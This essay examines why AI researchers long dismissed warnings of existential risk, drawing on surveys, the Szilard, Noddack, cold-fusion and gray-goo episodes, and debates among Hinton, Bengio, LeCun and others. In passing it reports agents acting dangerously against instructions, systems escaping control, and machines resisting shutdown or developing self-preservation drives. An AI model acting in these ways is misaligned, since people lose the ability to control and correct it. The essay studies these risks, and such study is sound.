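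People have drawn different lessons from the failures so far. If developers can study small accidents and correct their causes, the accidents are useful, and Ben Garfinkel's hope that people will learn from weaker machines looks sensible. Bengio was more pessimistic in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026. He said that agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions", and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions. The important question is whether developers can correct failures as fast as the machines advance, and one bad summer is not enough evidence to answer it.

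### The case against alarm in 2026

The most carefully reasoned dissent comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than what AI can do. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

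This is a much stronger position than Ng's in 2015, because new mathematical proofs do not count against it. It is strongest on economic effects, since a hospital cannot reorganise itself in a week, however capable its software. It is less convincing on loss of control, because a system that escapes does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt it. Kapoor and his co-authors could answer that organisations decide what access a system has, and that resilient ones would contain the damage. The disagreement is then about whether attackers and runaway systems would improve faster than defences, which can be partly measured.

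In October 2024 LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* that fears that AI threatens humanity were "complete B.S." Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* mentions many debates with LeCun and calls him a friend. LeCun has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have no adequate model of the physical world. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds such "world models". He also holds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build guardrails into a machine's objectives.

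The proofs of 2026 count against low estimates of what language models can do, but LeCun could be right that machines need something else to act competently in the physical world. If so, the experiments on reward-seeking might not apply to those machines. But LeCun proposes machines that plan their actions to satisfy explicit objectives within explicit limits. Such a machine would be closer than a chatbot to the one in Omohundro's older argument, and its safety would depend on how well people had written the objectives and limits.

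Others object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as misinformation and biased software. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Its proponents hold that such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns politicians towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk does distract people, that is no reason to think the danger is unreal.

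### What did the persuading?

The old arguments about AI risk became urgent to Bengio and Hinton only after machines did something they had not expected. Bengio had read Russell's arguments in 2019, understood them, and carried on as before. Hinton's comparison of digital and biological intelligence was a newer argument, but he took it seriously only after PaLM surprised him. Bart Selman had described the same order of events after computers learned to see and hear.

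That is a reasonable response from people who mainly objected that the warnings came too early. A capable machine should matter less to someone who thought the argument itself was faulty, because even if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not show that it would resist being switched off.

The speakers' standing probably mattered more to the public than to researchers. Advocates had been able to cite prominent scientists for years. In 2017 MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answered the charge that people worried about AI looked like cranks by listing respected scientists, including Russell, Selman, Eric Horvitz and Hinton, though Hinton later admitted that he had ignored the threat. The surveys suggest that researchers were not waiting for his lead. The share who wanted more priority for safety research had already reached 69 percent in the summer of 2022,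 before ChatGPT and before either man publicly changed his mind, and it rose by only one percentage point in the following year.

Fame seems to have affected what people were willing to say. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, Bengio said that many people had been worried but had kept quiet "for fear of being judged". Hinton and Bengio had little to fear, since Hinton was at the end of his career and Bengio had a secure post and his field's highest honours. This fits Zuckerman and Lederberg's suggestion that risky problems fall to people who are either marginal or secure. By October 2026, many other scientists were speaking out too (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

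Public attention rose sharply in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Later that month Altman told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that such worries were no reason to pause development. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had long distrusted people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, and Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many listeners suspected the warnings were a marketing stunt. That suspicion is fair for executives, who benefit if their products sound powerful, but it fits Hinton and Coxon poorly because both gave up good jobs.

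A sincere researcher can still forecast badly. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do the work better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals were still training them. His knowledge of neural networks gives a good deal of weight to his views on what they can learn, but much less to his views on when they will learn it or what will happen once they are in use.

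## Four comparable episodes in physics and nanotechnology

Nobody can yet say whether the warnings about superintelligence are right, but scientists have settled or largely settled some earlier claims that other scientists found just as hard to believe. Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and Ida Noddack's suggestion that a uranium nucleus might break apart proved correct, while the claim of cold fusion did not. Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines might destroy all life, but later called the scenario obsolete.

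### Szilard and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from the atom were "moonshine". The news reached New Zealand within two days, and the Otago Daily Times reported it in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) under the words "A theory exploded". Rutherford had good grounds, because physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and this used far more energy than it released. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed.

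Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his answer to the following day. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could set off two more reactions, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After n rounds there would be

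2ⁿ

neutrons. By the eightieth round that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, enough to split every nucleus in nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard did not know which element would do this, or whether any would. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls his 1934 patent "a confused mess". Its main example relied on a double neutron, two neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. Carbon would absorb a double neutron and emit a single one, and beryllium would absorb the single one and emit a double one. Each reaction would set off only one more, so the chain would never grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but Wellerstein calculates that this reaction uses up energy. He concludes that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the patent.

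A commenter on the post objected that the beryllium reaction did release energy according to the atomic masses published at the time, which were wrong. He also pointed out that Szilard's colleagues had not read the patent and doubted him because they thought atomic energy impossible. Wellerstein replied that it is bad history to pick out what Szilard got right and ignore the rest. He regards even Szilard's early mention of uranium as a coincidence, because Szilard did not expect its nucleus to split.

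Wellerstein has the better case about the patent, but doubting that a chain reaction would work is different from refusing to look for one. Szilard wanted to hire someone to test all 92 known elements, which he thought would cost about £2,000. Szilard recalled the physicist Patrick Blackett telling him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. The chemist Chaim Weizmann asked Michael Polanyi for advice, and Polanyi, who later defended scientists' habit of rejecting implausible claims, thought somebody ought to do the experiment. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

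### What Szilard gained by starting early

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in Berlin in December 1938. Szilard saw at once that it might be the reaction he needed. Early in 1939, about five and a half years after he had the idea, he found that fission releases extra neutrons. He had already assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and he now urged other physicists not to publish on chain reactions.

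Katja Grace, who later ran the surveys of AI researchers, studied Szilard because people often cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI, which commissioned her work, was urging early action on AI and might have welcomed a simple success story, but her conclusions, summarised in its *New report* (2015), are mixed. Szilard was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any before it, and that such weapons might matter greatly in the conflict with Germany. But his patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military in it.

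His campaign against publication was more successful. Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that American, British and Danish scientists agreed to keep quiet, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris published his own count of the neutrons released by fission. According to MIRI, Joliot's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

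The best-known result of Szilard's early start is the letter he persuaded Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt in 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* describes it as eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein thinks the letter made little difference. Roosevelt set up a committee that paid for modest experiments, and by 1941 American scientists had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. British scientists then worked out that the United States could build one. The committee's chairman did not pass on their report, and a British visitor had to persuade the science administrator Vannevar Bush in person. Bush then took control of the research and accelerated it.

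Szilard's example therefore supports early thinking more strongly than early action. His five years of thought required few resources and prepared him to act within weeks of hearing about fission. They also led to physicists' first serious system for withholding dangerous results. But he had little influence on governments until other people had evidence too. Early success in the laboratory might even have done harm. Physics World reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because the results might have helped Germany get the bomb first.

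### Noddack's objection to Fermi

In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi bombarded one element after another with neutrons. Many became radioactive and gave off electrons. Fermi explained in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* that the nucleus had absorbed a neutron, which then turned into a proton and emitted an electron. Each extra proton moves an element one place up the periodic table, so uranium, number 92 and the heaviest element then known, should become number 93.

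To check, he compared one of the radioactive products chemically with most of the elements from lead, number 82, to uranium. It matched none of them, so he suggested it might be a new element.

Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover the element rhenium, saw that Fermi's argument had not ruled out the elements lighter than lead. She wrote that it was "conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2012). These fragments would be familiar, much lighter elements.

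The chemical part of her objection was hard to fault, because a chemist who identifies a substance by elimination has to eliminate all the alternatives. Physicists could easily have accepted this without believing that nuclei break up. Her suggestion about fragments was premature in Stent's sense, because nobody could connect it to what physicists knew. In every known reaction a nucleus lost only a small piece, at most a helium nucleus. The accepted theory of radioactivity also implied that larger charged pieces would hardly ever escape the nucleus. When Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission in 1939, they recalled that people had considered much lighter products before but had always rejected them on physical grounds.

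Noddack's reputation may have counted against her, because she and her colleagues had announced the discovery of element 43 and other chemists could not confirm it. Neither she nor her critics tested her suggestion about uranium, although the test needed only a neutron source and careful chemistry. Fermi's supposed new elements became so well accepted that he named two of them in his Nobel Prize lecture in December 1938.

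That same month Hahn and Strassmann found barium, element 56, in uranium they had bombarded. They had been looking for an element close to uranium, and they doubted their own chemistry enough to allow for a "series of unusual coincidences". A few weeks later Hahn (1939) reported that he and Strassmann had conclusively shown that uranium produces barium, but they still thought that the supposed elements beyond uranium were real.

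Noddack had waited a little over four years for confirmation. Her idea and Szilard's could have helped each other. Szilard needed a reaction that releases neutrons, as fission does, so anyone looking for a chain reaction had a strong reason to look for the fragments Noddack had suggested. A serious test of her suggestion in 1934 could have brought the discovery of fission forward by years. It is doubtful that this would have been good, because Hahn and Strassmann worked in Nazi Germany.

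### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current between electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, which absorbs large amounts of deuterium. The jar gave off more heat than they thought any chemical process could explain, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium.

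If they were right, the world had a cheap new source of energy. But the claim contradicted decades of measurements. Deuterium nuclei repel each other and have to come extremely close together before they fuse, which normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), prepared for the US energy department, explained that the nuclei are more than twice as far apart in palladium as in ordinary deuterium gas. It calculated that in a quantity of that gas as massive as the sun, only one pair would fuse in a year.

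Fusion should also leave obvious traces. The commonest reactions release about 3 to 4 million electronvolts each, or roughly 5 to 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat therefore requires

1 / (5 to 6 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.5 to 2 × 10¹²

reactions a second. About half should emit a neutron, which would quickly give anyone standing beside the jar a dangerous dose of radiation. Fleischmann and Pons had reported about a billion times too few neutrons.

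Many laboratories tried the experiment anyway, some within hours. This was sensible even for people who thought success very unlikely, because the apparatus was cheap and the potential benefit was enormous. The panel sorted the results it received.

| | Groups reporting excess heat | Groups finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Published or submitted papers | 5 | 13 |
| Unpublished reports | 11 | 13 |

Most groups found no excess heat, but a substantial minority thought they saw some. The panel considered the quality of the evidence rather than just counting groups on each side. The heat measurements were difficult, and in many cells the gases could escape, so researchers had to assume how much energy left with them. In sealed cells that turned the gases back into water, most groups found no excess heat. When groups that had reported it sent their cells or materials to other laboratories, the effect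 usually disappeared. On their visits, the panel's members never saw a cell producing excess heat.

Supporters replied that the failed cells must have had the wrong palladium, too little current, or too little time. The panel found no such difference between the cells that seemed to work and those that did not. It also noted that supporters could give this reply to any negative result, so it did not claim to have disproved every report.

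By July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*, the panel had called the evidence unpersuasive in a draft of its report, and it reached the same conclusion in the final version in November. The panel opposed a special research programme but favoured modest support for careful experiments. It estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on the question in those few months. Though large for a negative result, that sum was very small compared with what a new source of energy would have been worth.

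Scientists did re-examine the cold fusion claims. A second government review in 2004 found them no more convincing than before, according to Physics Today's *Cold fusion gets chilly encore* (2005). Google later spent about $10 million on another re-examination, according to *Google funds cold fusion research*. The scientists who carried it out thought the original dismissal might have been too hasty, but they found no sign of the effect, as they reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019).

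Members of that team have since done similar-sounding work. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes a bench-top machine that loads a palladium target with deuterium electrochemically. The machine also fires deuterium at the target from a small accelerator, so the fusion is the ordinary kind. Loading the palladium raised the fusion rate by an average of 15 percent, Nature Asia reports, and the machine produced about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it consumed. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, thinks this vindicates the team's view that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying. The result does not support Fleischmann and Pons's claim to have measured excess heat.

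### Gray goo

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* imagined "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build things by putting molecules exactly where they belonged. An assembler that could build anything could also build a copy of itself. Drexler described one that took 1,000 seconds to do so. Ten hours is 36 such periods, so a single machine would become

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

If such machines could feed on living matter, people might not be able to stop them. A passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, calls this the "gray goo problem" and says it could begin with a simple laboratory accident.

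The arithmetic is the same as in Szilard's chain reaction, and Drexler later compared his own studies to the calculations physicists made before the Manhattan Project. Part of his idea also rested firmly on accepted knowledge. Bacteria are microscopic, build themselves out of molecules and double in number in well under an hour, so microscopic self-replicators are physically possible. But nobody knew how to build an artificial one, or whether it could outcompete living things that had been evolving for billions of years.

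The scenario became famous after 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired* and Michael Crichton published a thriller about it. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, then argued that assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) prints an exchange of letters between the two men. It reports that Smalley also feared that frightening stories would make nanotechnology lose its public support.

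Smalley had written that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to hold every atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, join molecules precisely without them. Smalley then asked how an assembler could work like a ribosome outside water, since machinery that depends on water cannot make steel or silicon. Drexler said it would work more like a factory, with conveyors and positioning arms bringing molecules together. In his last letter, Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably must be "very, very short".

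Drexler clearly won the argument about fingers. The question about reactions was much stronger, and he could answer it only with theory. The New Atlantis (2004) noted that no scientific case against his ideas had held up in the dozen years since he had set them out rigorously. That is some evidence for them, but critics can hardly refute a machine in detail when nobody has tried to build it. Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, which would have been more useful than an exchange of open letters.

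Neither man's position gave much support to the gray goo scenario, since Smalley thought the machines were impossible to build and Drexler thought they were unnecessary. In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories that cannot copy themselves would do the same work more simply and efficiently, so nobody had a reason to take on the difficult engineering of a runaway replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he adds that physical law does not rule it out. He worried more about people deliberately misusing advanced nanotechnology. The gray goo warning was therefore mistaken about accidents, but somebody might still build a replicator deliberately one day.

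Drexler also wrote that the scare had diverted attention from more serious risks and led other scientists to protect their own work by wrongly denying that molecular manufacturing was possible. The scare does not seem to have cost the field much money, since the US government's spending on nanotechnology roughly doubled between 2001 and 2004. Drexler still thought he had been right to discuss the dangers, but wished he had chosen a less catchy name. He might also have corrected the picture sooner. In a later comment in a nanotechnology journal, he wrote that his 1986 statements had become thoroughly obsolete within a few years, citing his own 1992 book, but the public correction did not come until 2004.

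### Signs that people could have seen at the time

Experts ignored or rejected all four claims, so their disapproval did not separate the true ones from the false. Judging by credentials would have favored Fleischmann, an eminent electrochemist and Fellow of the Royal Society, over Szilard, who had never worked in nuclear physics when he thought of the chain reaction. There was also a gap between each of the four claims and accepted knowledge, so the presence of a gap did not show which were true.

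Physicists raised the same objection to Noddack and to the Utah chemists, that electrical forces should prevent what they proposed. In Noddack's case the forces should keep large fragments from escaping a nucleus, and in the chemists' case they should keep two nuclei from meeting. The objection was much stronger against cold fusion, because physicists had measured the fusion of deuterium directly for decades. Nobody had ever looked for large fragments of uranium, and the theory that excluded them came from the study of much smaller particles. A careful person could have noticed these weaknesses in the case against Noddack in 1934.

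The clearest contrast is in what had happened to the obvious test.

| Claim | Test possible at the time | What people did | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1933 | Bombard each element and count the neutrons | Nobody paid for a full search | About five and a half years |
| Breakup of uranium, 1934 | Look for lighter elements among the products | Nobody tried until chemists found barium by accident | A little over four years |
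| Cold fusion, 1989 | Measure heat and neutrons from the same cell | Many groups tried, and most found nothing | Eight months |
| Gray goo, 1986 | None, because no assembler existed | Critics argued about feasibility | Eighteen years until Drexler's revision, and no experiment |

Szilard and Noddack had each pointed to an affordable experiment that nobody had done. Researchers had repeated the Utah chemists' experiment many times by the end of 1989, and Drexler had no experiment to offer. A lack of evidence is a weak objection to a claim when nobody has done the experiment that would test it. The claim may still be wrong. Szilard at first favoured beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

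The two pairs also differed in publicity. Szilard kept his patent secret and Noddack wrote for chemists, while cold fusion began with a press conference and gray goo with a popular book. Publicity is a much poorer guide, because Szilard had a special reason for secrecy and publicity would not have changed how uranium behaves.

These four cases cannot show how often such claims turn out to be true (the base rate), because they were chosen to include two that proved right and two that did not. Historians remember Szilard's patent because the bomb made it important, and hardly anyone would read it now if no element had behaved as he hoped. In a study of the bomb's development, Ord (2022) warns that a world-changing technology might not develop the same way twice, and recommends treating the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map.

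## What made the warnings seem implausible

AI researchers' disbelief is poor evidence of whether the warnings about AI were true, just as physicists' disbelief was poor evidence in the cases of Noddack and cold fusion. It still needs explaining, though. Eight features could have made the warnings seem implausible. In the table, "yes" means a feature was clearly present, and "unclear" means researchers left too little evidence of their motives. Many entries are matters of judgement.

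| Episode | No working system | Distant in time | Failed AI forecasts | Warners from outside | Science fiction or religion | Extreme stakes | No clear action | Threat to work or identity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing and Good, 1951–1970 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Mostly ignored |
| Wiener, 1960 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rejected or ignored |
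| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Mostly ignored |
| Omohundro and Yudkowsky, 2008–2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | AAAI panel sceptical |
| Bostrom and Russell, 2014–2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Widely disputed |
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Often called hype |
| Hinton and Bengio, since 2023 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Taken seriously by many |

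Seven episodes are too few to measure the effect of each of the eight features, which can be present or absent in 256 combinations. The episodes can still rule out some simple explanations. Warnings from insiders could fail, since Turing and Wiener were both insiders and had little effect. Warnings could also fail before the field had a record of broken promises, because AI researchers had made hardly any forecasts by 1951. Extreme stakes, science fiction and the threat to researchers' work were all still present after 2022, when far more researchers were listening, so none of them is enough to make a warning fail.

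Almost none of the eight features applied to GPT-2. OpenAI had a working model, was worried about misuse in the near future, and could simply delay the release. Many people dismissed the warning anyway, partly because the model was weak and partly because they suspected a publicity stunt. Suspicion that the people giving a warning stand to profit from it is therefore a ninth, fairly recent cause. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that twentieth-century companies fought regulation by casting doubt on known harms, whereas AI companies fill the debate with possible future ones. That charge may be fair to some companies, but it cannot explain the neglect of Turing, Good or Vinge, who had no AI to sell.

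### Better machines or better-known speakers?

After 2022, AI systems became much more capable, and Hinton and Bengio began to speak out about the risks. Either change could have made the warnings seem more plausible. Their effects are hard to separate because there is no clear case in which outsiders warned about capable machines while famous insiders stayed silent.

Some insiders also gave warnings while machines were weak, including Turing, Wiener and Stuart Russell, who began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. The AI researcher David Krueger recalls in *Diary of a doomer*, part 2, that researchers around him wrote Russell off as "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, meaning the methods that came before machine learning. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, but he apparently became an outsider when his colleagues changed their methods.

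The share of surveyed machine learning researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from just under half in 2016 to 69 percent in the summer of 2022, before Hinton and Bengio spoke out. This is the closest thing to a test of whether better machines alone changed researchers' views. Language models had improved greatly since 2016, but safety research had also grown and become more respectable, so better machines are not the only possible explanation.

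Better AI systems changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds, which helped give the warnings their better-known speakers. Krueger's history is similar. He had found the arguments about AI takeover he read online fairly good, but he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks and cut his estimate to a couple of decades, as he describes in *Diary of a doomer*, part 1. He then went to Montreal to study the subject.

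### Did researchers know the arguments?

Krueger expected the experts in Montreal to have good reasons not to worry, to look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have really thought about it. He found that they mostly had not thought about it. Bengio, one of his supervisors, told him that people worried because they "read too much science fiction". When Bengio sent the research group an article criticising an open letter about AI's dangers, Krueger objected, which led to a 66-email argument.

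In *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), Krueger called the main reasons for researchers' neglect of the risk "cultural and historical". By his account, after several rounds of hype had come to nothing, researchers narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks, such as autonomous driving, and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though the researchers themselves often didn't know the arguments.

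This fits the decades after 1973 well, when forecasts of human-level AI became rare, but not the 1960s, when leading researchers openly expected to succeed and still ignored Good. Krueger is also a campaigner. When he wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* in January 2026, he was running Evitable, a nonprofit formed to help society confront the risks of AI.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for a link between ignorance and scepticism. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Each then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

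The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the core of Omohundro's argument, while 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical tool. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so knowing little about the arguments did not stop many of them from taking the subject seriously.

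Field concludes that unfamiliarity correlates strongly with lower concern, but his figures show a weak link. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common:

0.23² ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

Knowledge correlated most strongly with the belief that people can always turn AIs off, at −0.30, or 9 percent of the variance. These figures may exaggerate the effect of knowledge, because worried people have more reason to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Knowing about instrumental convergence had no significant link with the view, held by 42 percent of respondents, that superhuman AI is too far away to worry about.

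The passages had no significant effect on opinion, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The passages took only about five minutes to read, and 87 people continued past them, about 22 per passage.

Long discussions with people worried about AI did little to change sceptics' minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25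 to 20 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion changed neither side's views much.

Most of those sceptics were not AI researchers, and researchers' reasons may differ. Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022 and put the main arguments for AI risk to them. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76 percent had heard of AI safety and 41 percent of AI alignment. Many objected that developers would test systems before using them, would not design goals that made a machine resist shutdown, or would solve alignment in the ordinary course of their work. Five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on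 their beliefs. People who agree to a long interview are probably more open-minded than most, but lack of exposure to the arguments seems to have been part of the explanation for at least some researchers.

### Reasons about the claim and reasons about its source

In 2021, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy catalogued objections and insults directed at people who warned about AI risk. Critics had called them "fearmongers", "luddite" and "paranoid", and their worries "crypto-religious" and "Terminator-like fantasies". These labels don't help in judging whether a machine would resist being switched off.

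The objections are more respectable than the insults. Yampolskiy listed 35 and classed only six as bias, including the complaint that safety researchers do not write code and the wish to keep quiet to protect research funding. Thirteen are technical, such as the claims that machines cannot improve themselves or that drives for self-preservation appear only if someone programs them. Five concern priorities, and the rest are mostly about ethics or the prospects of safety research. Yampolskiy still compares many sceptics to people who deny climate change, and he thinks a sharp person would find it hard to study the best literature and stay unconvinced of its merits. The superforecasters who stayed unconvinced after 80 hours are evidence against that.

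Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, was more sympathetic to researchers who had never examined the arguments. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Nobody has time to assess every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb to decide which ones deserve attention. Krueger listed eight such rules that would lead a busy researcher to ignore the danger from AI. A newsletter writer who replied to the original post found six of them compelling even after learning the arguments:

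- Past alarms about technology have usually been wrong.
- Nobody has given a concrete account of the threat.
- Nobody can test the claim.
- The claim is extreme.
- Existing AI systems give little sign of the danger.
- It is too far off for useful work.

The two rules missing from the reply were that the people giving warnings are outsiders and that the idea comes from science fiction. Both concern the source of the claim. An outsider is somewhat more likely to misunderstand the technology, but this matters very little once insiders have made the same argument. The six compelling rules are some evidence about whether the claim is true, because they concern the claim itself or the record of similar claims.

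The idea that AI could be dangerous appeared in fiction first. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to society, traces it to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, well before Turing and Wiener. Novelists choose ideas for their entertainment value, so an idea's appearance in a story is not evidence for or against it.

Threats to a researcher's livelihood or self-respect also have no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Another reader of Krueger's list suggested that a researcher who accepts the danger must either stop working on AI or stop feeling like a good person, and that dismissing the argument is easier. Bengio later admitted to something like this. Yampolskiy also reports that some senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared for the field's funding. People who give warnings have motives too. One commenter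 on the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that the people giving warnings are among the most important in history if they are right.

### The case that researchers rejected the warnings on their merits

Perhaps most researchers considered the arguments and found them weak. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some support for this. It used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, then compared the reasoning behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts, and differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its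 failures. However, podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, and the reasons they state may not be the ones that persuaded them.

The argument for danger also had real gaps, and some of the people who knew it best said so. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed the holes she saw in it. Its first step is that superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, either because such systems are useful or because training produces them unintentionally. A sceptic can doubt this step and every later one. If an argument has four steps and each has a 70 percent chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all four are right is

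0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

The superforecasters distrusted long theoretical arguments of this sort. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* defends a similar instinct by pointing out that human progress has survived many disasters and that even very good theories are often wrong. But the calculation depends on which outcome people treat as normal. The worried group thought survival required many things to go right, but a commenter said the sceptics' summary of the group's position left this out. If survival also takes four steps at 70 percent each, it too has only a 24 percent chance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether disaster or survival needs special explanation, which multiplying probabilities cannot settle.

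A researcher can also accept that the danger is possible and still rank it low. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to their mid-2024 survey. Only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. Each respondent could name only one worry, so more than 3 percent may have thought existential risk was real, but few ranked it first even after ChatGPT's release.

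The critics' reasons are harder to assess because they did not write them down carefully. Swoboda and colleagues found the opposing case often in newspapers and opinion pieces, but found hardly any scholarly publications that set it out systematically. The reasons may still have been good, but they went largely unchecked. For most of the period between 1973 and 2012, the available evidence justified doubting that the danger was close, but gave much weaker support for assuring the public that it was remote in every sense.

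### Which causes mattered most?

The lack of a working system probably mattered most. Such systems were lacking to some degree in every episode that researchers mostly ignored, and less so as opinion changed. The superforecasters said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, which theory had not done. Some of Gates's interviewees wanted examples in existing systems before they would consider working on the problem.

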